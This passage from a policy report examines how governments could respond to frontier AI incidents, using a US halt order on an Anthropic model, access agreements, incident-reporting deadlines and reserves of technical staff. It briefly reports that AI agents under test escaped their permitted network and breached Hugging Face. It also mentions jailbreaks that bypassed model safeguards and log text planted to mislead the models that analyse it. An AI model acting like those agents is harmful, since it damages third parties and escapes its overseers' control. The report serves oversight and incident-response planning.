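The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to CAISI, as the US institute was then called. His answer leaves open whether anyone at CAISI had studied Amazon's report before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler also confirmed that there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval for an "is informed" letter. Skipping them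 saved time on 12 June but removed a chance for someone to question the evidence.

CAISI examined the model's safeguards in the following weeks. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI had been able to give officials that assessment of the old safeguards on the first night, the officials might have chosen a milder measure.

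### What a purpose-built power would have changed

A law written for AI could have let officials specify which function or service to stop, regardless of users' nationality. They might have ordered Anthropic to send all security-related requests to an older model, as it now does with requests that the new classifier blocks. That might not have satisfied them, because the report described a way around this kind of filter. Even so, an order to suspend the whole service would have been clearer and could have let Anthropic's foreign engineers keep working on a fix.

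The letter gave no specifics about the national security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. The company had to work out which report had caused the order before it could dispute or fix anything. A law could require written reasons on the first day, with a confidential annex for details that would help attackers. Publishing the rest would help other developers, who cannot learn the government's standard from a private letter to a competitor. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said the episode illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

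A review deadline would probably have made the most difference. The order was to stay in force until BIS sent another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026). If the order had expired after 72 hours, the government would have had to justify an extension by Monday evening, 15 June. Anthropic's technical staff were at the Commerce Department that day, so both sides could have presented their evidence. An official or judge might still have extended the halt.

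The technical dispute is over how to decide when a model needs controls, and no wording would have settled it. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two tests. An incremental-risk test asks how much the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, while a capability test asks only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence that other models can find the same flaws depends on the incremental-risk test. Under the capability test, that defence would not matter, and nearly every frontier model could face restrictions. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the stricter capability test, because a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread.

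Whichever of these tests a legislature chooses, officials must still establish the facts. The incremental test at least allows a quick first check. Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other public models by the evening of the order, so an institute that kept older models ready could probably have done the same. Predicting the next jailbreak is much harder. Even with a good prediction, officials would not know which restrictions to impose because, as Hoefer points out, no published standard links CAISI's findings to particular restrictions.

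Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. With such a scale, the two sides could have identified which rating they disputed. But AI developers have an interest in a scale that produces few halts, so a public body should test the ratings before relying on them.

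### What the government has not disclosed

The risk evaluation that Kessler mentioned is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what officials knew when they acted. Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had personally raised concerns with the White House. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. If true, the report would help explain why an order prompted by a jailbreak was about foreigners and military intelligence. Some critics instead suspect a political motive, because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic.

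The rules for the next case are also secret. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), in August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework for testing models before release but declined to publish it. Kessler told the committee that companies that do not follow the voluntary route now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

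## Agreeing access with developers before a crisis

When the US government halted Claude Fable 5 in June, officials checked most of Amazon's evidence only after the order had gone out. An access agreement is meant to let officials start such checks on the first night of a crisis. The US institute already had an agreement with Anthropic, so having one is not enough. Its terms matter, and so does whether people are used to working under them.

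### Dormant studies and dormant contracts

Medical researchers had a similar problem in 2020. A study of patients needs a protocol (a written plan), ethical approval, willing hospitals and rules on data, and settling these often takes months. ISARIC, an international research network, had already written a protocol for collecting samples and data from patients with any severe emerging infection. A British ethics committee approved it in 2013, and it went unused between outbreaks. Researchers activated it for the new coronavirus on 17 January 2020, two weeks before Britain confirmed its first case.

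RECOVERY, the British trial that found the first drug shown to reduce COVID-19 deaths, had no protocol written in advance. Researchers in Oxford wrote the first draft on 10 March 2020, and the first patient joined nine days later. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Much of what the trial needed already existed, including a national network of research staff, hospitals within a single health service, and patient records that researchers could link. Regulators reviewed the plan in days, and the chief medical officers urged hospitals to take part. RECOVERY is a famous success, but many other trials that began that spring recruited too few patients to find anything.

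Vaccine contracts were harder to apply to a new disease. Britain had signed dormant contracts with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter for pandemic influenza vaccine, and it activated them when the 2009 pandemic began. Several European governments held similar contracts when COVID-19 arrived, but these covered only influenza, so governments had to negotiate new ones from scratch. A contract that reserved factory capacity for several types of vaccine would have been more likely to help. The EU began paying for such capacity in 2023.

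The ISARIC protocol worked for a new disease because it described a function rather than naming a product for one threat, as the contracts did. An access agreement should therefore commit developers to functions that apply in any emergency, such as giving investigators a model's activity logs within four hours. If it covers only tests of hacking ability, it will not help when a model turns out to be good at designing biological viruses. RECOVERY is an example of how a working system can matter more than an unused document. An institute that asks a developer for records every month will probably get them faster in a crisis than one that has never asked.

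### What an agreement should settle

The agreement has to start with a list of models, which should include unreleased ones and versions that only the company's staff use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

It should then say how deep the access goes, because different kinds of access answer different questions:

- Through an interface, testers send the model requests and read its answers. This is enough to check whether a reported jailbreak works, especially if they can also use a version without safeguards.
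- With access to the weights, specialists can examine the model's internal workings or retrain it to see what it can be made to do. They will rarely need this on the first night, and it carries the greatest risk of theft, so they may have to do the work on the developer's own computers.
- Logs record what the model did and for which account. They can show who is behind an attack and whether it is still going on.

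In an emergency involving an agent, investigators will usually need the logs first. Comparing records quickly showed who had attacked Hugging Face, which testing OpenAI's model would not have done. Investigators should get the original logs as well as the company's summary, because even a cooperative developer can give an incomplete account. Anthropic, for example, overlooked a whole set of records when it searched for its own incidents.

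An agreement saves the most time by setting response deadlines. In the invented time budget used earlier, a body needed 72 hours to verify an incident and 84 hours for the whole response. Suppose 40 of the 72 hours were spent finding the right person at the company and waiting for lawyers to approve the release of the logs. If the agreement required the company to provide the logs within 4 hours, verification would take 36 hours and the whole response 48, even if analysing the logs took just as long. In the four-day attack, that would raise the share of damage prevented from an eighth to a half.

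The remaining terms look routine, but any of them can hold up a response if the two sides first discuss it during an emergency:

- Contacts: each side names a person and a deputy who can be reached at any hour and who have authority to release records or ask for them.
- Secure premises: both sides agree on a room, computers and staff with security clearance. Otherwise officials who hold secret intelligence about an attacker cannot show it to the engineers who could act on it.
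- Confidentiality: the agreement states which other agencies and foreign institutes may see the material, and how the body will protect users' conversations and trade secrets.
- Liability: it settles who pays if a test damages a system or someone steals the weights. It should also settle who bears the cost if a company suspends a customer at the body's request and the suspicion proves wrong.
- Publication: the developer gets a fixed time to correct errors and point out details that would help attackers, but it cannot veto the findings.
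- Refusal: if the records do not arrive on time, the request goes to a named executive within hours, and then to a regulator that can compel the company.

The last of these is the hardest for an institute without legal powers. Unless a regulator backs it, the institute can only end the agreement or make the refusal public, and neither will get it the logs that night.

### The American and British agreements

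The US institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

These agreements give good access for testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can see what a model can do once someone gets past its protections. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow work in classified settings. But the announcement does not mention response deadlines, contacts outside office hours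 or a right to activity logs, which are the terms an emergency response would depend on.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found two other gaps in the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out some frontier companies. The May additions reduced the number of companies left out, but an incident could still begin at one that has not signed an agreement.

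Britain's institute also depends on developers' consent. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that governments should be able to test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that several had released models without letting the institute test them first. Relations have since become closer, and the institute was among those that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Voluntary cooperation can be very fast once it is working. In September 2025, OpenAI said that it had fixed, within one business day, two security flaws that the American institute found in one of its agents, but in that case the company wanted the flaws fixed as much as the testers did.

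### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a second channel for access, mostly outside the institute. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. NIST, the institute's parent agency, had only a consulting role. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. The NSA director decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release.

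As a preparation for emergencies, this arrangement shares some of the weakness of the influenza contracts. A model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon may fall outside the definition. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could take part and offer only two days. The period ends when the first partners receive the model, although many problems appear later. Amazon, for example, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards two days after the release. The order does not provide for access to logs or staff once a model is in use.

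The Congressional Research Service said further gaps could arise if developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers. The order provides no new money for the work.

The administration met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it in September. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...*, listed what outsiders still could not tell, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it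 does, the British institute could lose the early access it relies on to act quickly.

Early in November the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. There is good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer or an attacker could prepare for them. That reason does not apply to contact procedures, deadlines or the rules on refusal, which a company must see before it can train its night staff to follow them.

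### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The first big test of voluntary access came before the framework existed. In late June, the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release its next model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

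OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company saw this as the quickest way to a general release. But it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. On 8 July, Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that the general release would follow the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

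The request worked quickly and was much less disruptive than the June shutdown, because no customer lost a service they were already using. It is less clear that OpenAI complied voluntarily. The request came two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which the Center for American Progress argues was an implicit threat to every other developer. The centre is a critic of the administration and offers no direct evidence of OpenAI's motives, but a company in that position would have been careless to ignore the precedent.

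An implied threat is a poor substitute for legal authority, even when it produces the same result. Just Security, an online law journal, points out that the government could lawfully require approval before release only under an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress. A developer that refused to comply might therefore win in court, and officials would find this out during a crisis. It is also unclear what the government may ask for, so each request has to be negotiated separately.

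### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission two powers of access to general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from a provider. Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can require access through an interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must state the legal basis and reasons for each demand and set a deadline. A provider that refuses access, or gives incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request, risks the same fine as one that defies an order to withdraw a model.

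The Act sets no minimum response time, so the Commission could ask for logs by the next morning. An evaluation would take longer, because the AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It may then evaluate a model only if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. The office could prepare by agreeing with the board how to consult it within hours, and by drafting the demand with only the model's name and the reasons left blank.

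Like the power to withdraw a model, these powers mostly do not cover models that a company is still developing. They are also so new that there is little record of their use to judge them by.

### Voluntary and compulsory access compared

Voluntary access is probably faster when both sides want the same thing, because engineers can talk to testers directly and nobody has to prove that a legal condition has been met. Voluntary access becomes much slower, or fails, when the facts may embarrass the company. For example, Anthropic left Rep. Casar's August question unanswered.

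Compulsory access is more reliable than voluntary access because companies face consequences for refusing. It also reaches companies that would never sign an agreement, if the law covers them and they have something to lose in the country concerned. LawAI, a legal research institute, cites the summer's incidents as grounds for compulsion. Its managing director for US law and policy, Mackenzie Arnold, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and asked for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use models internally. In *Send Them In*, a commentary on the same events, Leicht complains that the public rarely receives a full account of what went wrong. He wants the government to secure access for independent evaluators, so that they can investigate incidents and also oversee safety practices before anything happens.

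A legal demand can produce the documents it describes, but candour is harder to compel. An engineer's hunch that a model has been behaving oddly may not be in any document, and if everything a company says can lead to a fine or a halt order, its lawyers will want to check each answer first. American aviation addresses this problem by separating the body that receives reports from the one that punishes. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they reported within ten days.

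AI safety institutes could have the same advantage over regulators, as long as developers believe the two are separate. That is now in doubt in the United States, because the institute's informal reporting line to the White House has raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer might reasonably hesitate to share an early suspicion with people who answer, even informally, to officials who could shut the company down.

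The best arrangement is probably a voluntary agreement for everyday work, backed by legal power. The institute would first ask for records under the agreement, which would settle most requests. If the company missed a deadline, a regulator could demand the same records and fine the company for withholding them. The law could also bar the regulator from basing a penalty on what staff volunteered in good faith, but still let it use the logs and order a halt. Without those exceptions, a company could protect a dangerous model by disclosing its problems early.

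### Evaluators inside the laboratories

All of these arrangements start with a request from outside, so somebody outside must first suspect a problem. An evaluator already working inside the company might notice it earlier. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed placing evaluators inside companies, modelled on the resident inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator stations at power plants. They also proposed that a government agency regularly interview developers' employees, which would be cheaper and might reveal concerns that nobody had thought serious enough to report.

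One developer has since supported the idea. Amodei (2026) proposed in an earlier essay that companies give embedded evaluators access like that of employees, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he makes such evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Anthropic committed to providing this access without waiting for a law or for its competitors, and has begun working with evaluators. Amodei adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Six companies signed the accord in September, but it is voluntary and concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

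In the Hugging Face breach, an evaluator who saw the alert of 27 June and had the right to telephone a public body without asking permission could have warned that body 11 days before the attack began. But OpenAI's own staff saw the alert and let the test continue, and an outsider might have made the same judgement. An evaluator's advantage would come more from different incentives and a second line of escalation than from being better at spotting danger.

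Who employs the evaluators also matters. Nuclear resident inspectors work for the regulator, which limits how long they stay at one plant to keep them from growing too close to its staff. A company can send home an evaluator it has invited. If legislators adopt the idea, they could let a public body choose or approve the evaluators, protect them from removal while an incident is open, and require the company to show them its alerts as they arise.

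### Reporting deadlines

Where no evaluator is present, a public body usually learns of an incident from the developer, and several laws now set deadlines for reporting. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the shortest deadline, as part of a scheme based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger. Anything that weakened a claim in this argument would count as an incident, even if nobody had been hurt. The company would report it immediately, and within 24 hours at most. A government agency would then coordinate emergency containment where appropriate, and investigators would get extensive access to the model, including some access to its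 internal workings.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock | Who receives it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Learning of a critical safety incident | DIGIT, the state's new AI office | From January 2027 |
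| EU, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under the code of practice, 2 to 15 days | Learning that the model was involved in a serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Learning of a serious incident | National authorities | In effect from December 2027 or August 2028 |
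| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours | Discovering an event that weakens the national security case | A government agency | Not law |

The EU has two separate sets of deadlines for reporting AI incidents. One applies to developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google. A voluntary code of practice gives them 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers that have not signed the code must still by law report without undue delay. The other set applies to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices.

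The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so a frontier developer cannot cite the delay as a reason not to report. However, a hospital that relies on a diagnostic system will wait longer for that system's maker to come under the rules.

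When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how long it is. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 19 July. If the clock had started then, a report would have been due on 20 July under Ortega's rule, 22 July under New York's, 24 July under the EU code's five-day limit and 3 August under California's. The attack had ended on 13 July, so all of these reports would have come too late to stop it. If the clock had started with the alert of 27 June, the first three reports would have been due by 2 July, before the attack began, and California's on 12 July.

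None of these rules would clearly have applied. California's definition of a loss-of-control incident requires death or injury, New York's law was not yet in force, the EU largely exempts testing before release, and Ortega's proposal covers only models in public use. As with the changes suggested for H.R. 9917, a better rule would cover internal tests and require only a brief initial notice. The reporting deadline could run from the moment an agent first gets outside its permitted network.

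Such a rule would produce many more reports, most of them about harmless faults. That is tolerable if a first notice takes ten minutes to write and the recipient can sort the notices quickly. But if every notice starts a formal investigation, companies will spend the first day arguing about whether they have to send one.

### Someone to receive the report

A reporting deadline binds only the developer. SB 53, for example, sets no deadline for California's emergency office to act on reports, and the office cannot order a developer to stop running a model. If a developer files 24 hours after discovering an incident, but the report then waits through the 63-hour weekend from the earlier time budget, nobody reads it until 87 hours after the discovery. A developer that took the full 72 hours but reported to a desk with someone on duty would get help sooner.

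The false tip to the Philadelphia police was marked as spam, which shows how easily a message can fail to reach a person. A true warning about an AI incident could look just as odd if a stranger sent it through a public web form. Amazon avoided this problem in June by calling officials it knew. An agency can give people without such contacts a similar chance by publishing a telephone number, keeping a trained person available to answer it, and telling that person which officials to call, even at night.

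The duty officer who receives an incident report should be able to invoke the access agreement at once, without first asking a lawyer whether the incident qualifies, and to pass the case to an official who can order action. The officer needs written instructions for both steps because they may never have handled a real case. People who receive reports from other countries also need to be able to act on them. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. The hotline will be useful only if the people answering it on each side can reach their own country's developers.

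A public body that receives logs during a crisis will need analysts who can start interpreting them immediately, even overnight. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 events to analyse from a single intrusion.

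## Keeping technical staff in reserve

Few public bodies can afford to employ enough analysts for a crisis, so most would have to borrow people when one comes. England's National Health Service (NHS) tried this on a large scale in 2020. Volunteers came forward quickly, but the NHS had trouble putting them to work.

### The returning clinicians of 2020

In March 2020, NHS England wrote to clinicians who had left within the past three years, and later to those who had left earlier. Parliament quickly passed emergency legislation that let retired staff register again. According to Healthcare Digital's *Over 2,000 staff have returned to NHS to fight COVID-19*, about 25,000 people reportedly signed up, but hospitals had taken on only 1,600 by April. MDDUS's *Significant response in plea to retired NHS staff* (2020) gave a much higher figure of nearly 5,000 back at work by 14 April. Another 10,300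 had passed their checks and were waiting for a role.

Official figures from July help explain why the counts differ. NHS England's *Focus on recruitment* reported that 15,245 people had completed pre-employment checks. The scheme had "deployed" 8,755 of them to acute services "for employment", which seems to mean that it had passed their names to hospitals. Only 2,140 were listed as employed. According to NHS England's *Clinicians considering a return to the NHS*, the number employed later passed 4,000, about a quarter of the number cleared by July.

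Registration caused little of the delay. In HSJ's *Almost 1,300 former NHS staff have returned to work*, a former consultant said the medical regulator's part was "very easy and very quick". A week later, NHS England sent the consultant a form about skills and availability, but the consultant heard nothing after that. Paperwork delayed others. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, found that returning staff had to complete 19 forms, including proof of training in fire safety and in preventing radicalisation. NHS England eventually dropped six of the forms.

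Nobody was responsible for the whole process. In *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Whately (2020) said that each employer made the final decision and that the government had no average figure for how long checks and deployment took. The scheme had no target time because some steps were outside its control, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*.

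The numbers were low partly because hospitals coped with the first wave and NHS England needed fewer returners than it had expected. Returners were easier to use when someone had a specific job for them. Midlands and Lancashire CSU's *Bringing back staff to continuing healthcare* describes a project that recruited them to help clear 38,484 overdue care assessments within six months. NHS South, Central and West reported that a regional bureau in south-west England that kept in touch with returners placed 279 family doctors and several hundred nurses and midwives.

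An agency with a standing reserve checks, trains and places staff before anyone needs them. The UK Public Health Rapid Support Team, set up by the government in 2016, aims to send specialists to an outbreak abroad within 48 hours. It has a small permanent team and a list of reservists, and its members do research between outbreaks. *Our plans to tackle the COVID-19 backlog* (2022) reports that the NHS had deployed 17,000 reservists by February 2022 and planned to recruit 3,000 more. This shows that a health service can build a large reserve, but not how quickly the reservists arrived.

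### How many people it takes to cover the night

A week has 168 hours. After leave, illness and training, an employee with a 40-hour contract might be available for 32 of them, so the number of people a body needs is:

people = posts × 168 ÷ 32

One post staffed at all hours therefore needs 5.25 people, and four posts need 21. The four posts might be a duty officer who receives reports, an analyst who reads logs, a tester who tries to reproduce the fault, and a specialist in the systems under attack, such as hospital networks.

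Covering four posts would take 21 people, a large share of the UK AI Security Institute's staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the total at roughly 100 employees in May, while the institute itself lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. Even on the institute's own count, 21 people would equal about a fifth of its technical staff, and they would be unavailable for ordinary testing. The institute will probably grow, since in October the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

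The US centre is in a much weaker position. ABC News calls it "tiny" and gives its budget as $10 million a year. If each specialist costs $250,000 with overheads, the budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing, and four posts would take more than half of those people. The centre has also lost staff and two directors this year. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs NIST (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), so an urgent decision to call in outside help could depend on someone with another full-time job.

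The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Without these reports, outside specialists can't learn the centre's current methods in advance and would have to learn them during an emergency, which makes it harder to build a reserve.

A small body could staff only the duty officer's post around the clock, which takes 5.25 people, and keep specialists on call for the other three posts. In an emergency, nine specialists could cover those three posts by each working five 12-hour shifts a week, but few people can keep up those hours for more than a week or two. At normal hours the three posts need 16 people, and a small body is unlikely to have that many with the right skills. Its own staff could handle the first few days, but it would need reservists to relieve them if the emergency continued.

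### Reserves that already exist

The nearest working model is the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which helps governments and EU institutions respond to serious cyber incidents. It consists of contracts with 47 private companies (Poireault, 2026, *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, buys the companies' services in advance and assesses requests for help. The contracts can allow time not used on incidents to be spent on prevention and preparation (ENISA, *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*). An AI body could copy this arrangement and, when there is no crisis, have reservists test models or check that access agreements work.

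The reserve is small for the area it covers. The European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) puts the EU contribution at €36 million, from a 2025–2027 programme. Split equally, that would give each company about €255,000 a year, enough for a few specialists at most. In June 2026 the EU also gave Ukraine the right to call on the reserve, so one large attack could lead several governments to ask for the same people.

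The reserve's record is too short to show whether it saves time. Cyber Europe 2026 was the first exercise in that series to test the reserve, and it required participants to follow ENISA's procedures for requesting help, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. ENISA plans to analyse the findings in after-action reports. If these reports include the time from a request to the arrival of help, they will be more useful to an AI body than the number of companies in the reserve.

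Other reserves have had problems that an AI body could avoid. Michigan's volunteer cyber corps, founded in 2013, could deploy only after the governor had declared a state of emergency. The state changed the law in 2017 so that the volunteers could help with smaller incidents. *The Union Civil Protection Mechanism's rescEU reserve* (European Court of Auditors, 2026) found that the EU's reserve of firefighting aircraft, medical supplies and other disaster equipment was valuable, but that in some cases it was planned without information on what member states needed. A deadline for spending pandemic recovery money also hampered some of the planning. Before it starts recruiting, an AI body should therefore decide which posts it cannot fill.

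### What to settle with each reservist

Security clearance has to come first because it often takes months. Rules that favour citizens would exclude many good candidates. For example, the leader of the British institute's red team is an American. A reserve could have a small cleared group to handle secret intelligence and a larger group that works only on unclassified logs and tests.

The call-up contract should bind the employer as well as the reservist. Military reservists in Britain and the United States have a legal right to return to their jobs, and AI reservists would need similar protection. The contract could require a reservist to be online within four hours and, if necessary, on site the next day. It should also specify who is liable for mistakes and what the reservist may tell the employer afterwards. Without the employer's agreement, the body would have only a list of people who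 want to help, much like the NHS in April 2020.

A reserve cannot realistically match industry pay. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the British institute earn up to £145,000 a year, or about £660 per working day, and many of them turned down pay packages worth millions. Someone on £2 million a year earns about £9,100 per working day. A reserve can pay the government rate, perhaps from a contingency fund, and rely on people's willingness to serve for a few weeks. If the reserve lets a developer make up the difference, the reservist remains on that developer's payroll during the investigation.

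Each reservist also needs a working account, a secure computer and access to the AI model that the body has chosen for its own analysis. Passwords expire and software changes, so reservists should log in and analyse real logs on every training day. Minor AI incidents would provide plenty of these logs. Four training days a year for 40 people come to 160 working days, which is less than one full-time employee works in a year.

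Reservists need to rotate both during and between emergencies. During an emergency, each reservist might work at most two weeks, in shifts that overlap long enough to hand over the evidence. Between emergencies, membership could lapse after two years unless the person still works with current models, because someone who left a developer in 2024 may know very little about the agents of late 2026.

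### Investigators who work for the companies

The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that a reserve would investigate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wrote in 2025 that technical expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies. An engineer from the affected developer may want to protect colleagues. An engineer from a rival would see the developer's trade secrets, and the rival could gain customers from a halt order.

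Changing employer doesn't remove every conflict of interest. A former employee may still own shares, and anyone who knows that a halt order is coming could profit by trading on it. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. He called the decision "expensive" when The New York Times interviewed him in May. Anthropic had been worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by the time of the interview, might soon be worth $900 billion. Few people would give up that much to serve for a few days a year, so a reserve that required every member to sell would lose many of its best candidates.

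Governments can have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British government biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The laboratory is separate from the AI Security Institute, but ministers who depend on the companies for one project may find it harder to act against them over another. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve's ownership screening checks whether people or entities outside the EU and other approved countries control its contractors. It would not reveal that a European contractor earns most of its income from the developer under investigation.

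An AI reserve therefore needs its own register of each member's employer, investments, research funding and job offers. If it is up to date, a duty officer can exclude people with conflicts of interest within minutes. But these exclusions can leave too few people. Suppose 24 of a reserve's 40 members work for four developers, six at each. An incident at one developer would rule out its six employees, leaving 34 members. If employees of rival developers were also excluded, only 16 would remain. Covering three posts around the clock takes all 16, so a single illness would leave a gap.

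Recusal also requires knowing which company is involved. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until four days after it announced the intrusion. An AI body that called up reservists in those four days could have given an OpenAI engineer the logs of an attack by OpenAI's own agents. Until investigators know the source, reservists from AI developers should not handle the evidence alone.

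Academics are an alternative because universities pay their salaries, but some depend on developers for grants, free computing or early access to models, and few have seen the internal logs of a commercial AI service. Independent evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research have more of that experience, having examined the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's request. But they also need developers' cooperation for much of their work, and could lose future access if they report a harsh finding.

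Secondments, in which a specialist joins the institute full time for a year or two, bring in more recent knowledge. The British institute already relies on people doing what some call a "tour of duty". Its chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But people on secondment who expect to return to industry may avoid upsetting a future employer. A one-year ban on handling a former employer's cases would cover the first half of a two-year secondment, when the person's inside knowledge is most useful.

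Allied institutes can lend staff who have no job or shares at the affected company. In April the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and its findings came out six days after the company announced the model. Institutes in Britain, the United States and Australia could also cover much of the night for one another. But if an incident affected several countries, each institute would need its own staff. A government may also refuse to show foreign officials its citizens' conversations with a model, or be reluctant to let them investigate a company it sees as a national asset.

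AI systems could reduce the number of people needed, since Hugging Face found that they can analyse logs much faster. The British institute has found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI can carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. A model that can carry out such an attack can probably help to reconstruct one. However, the best model for the job may come from the company under investigation, and it may have the same fault as the agent that caused the incident. An attacker can also leave text in the logs that misleads the model reading them. Using two models from different developers would help, as long as a person checks the log entries that would be used to justify a halt order.

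No source of reservists is both expert and free of conflicts of interest, so the body has to limit what each person decides. A developer's engineers can explain what a log entry means, and other people can check the explanation against the rest of the log. The body's own staff, or reservists without a stake in the company, should decide whether an agent is still running and whether the evidence justifies a halt order. Every shift therefore needs someone who can follow the engineers' explanations and notice when one is wrong. If that person is always a permanent employee, the body needs at least five or six people with those skills before it calls up any reservists.

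## Setting aside emergency money

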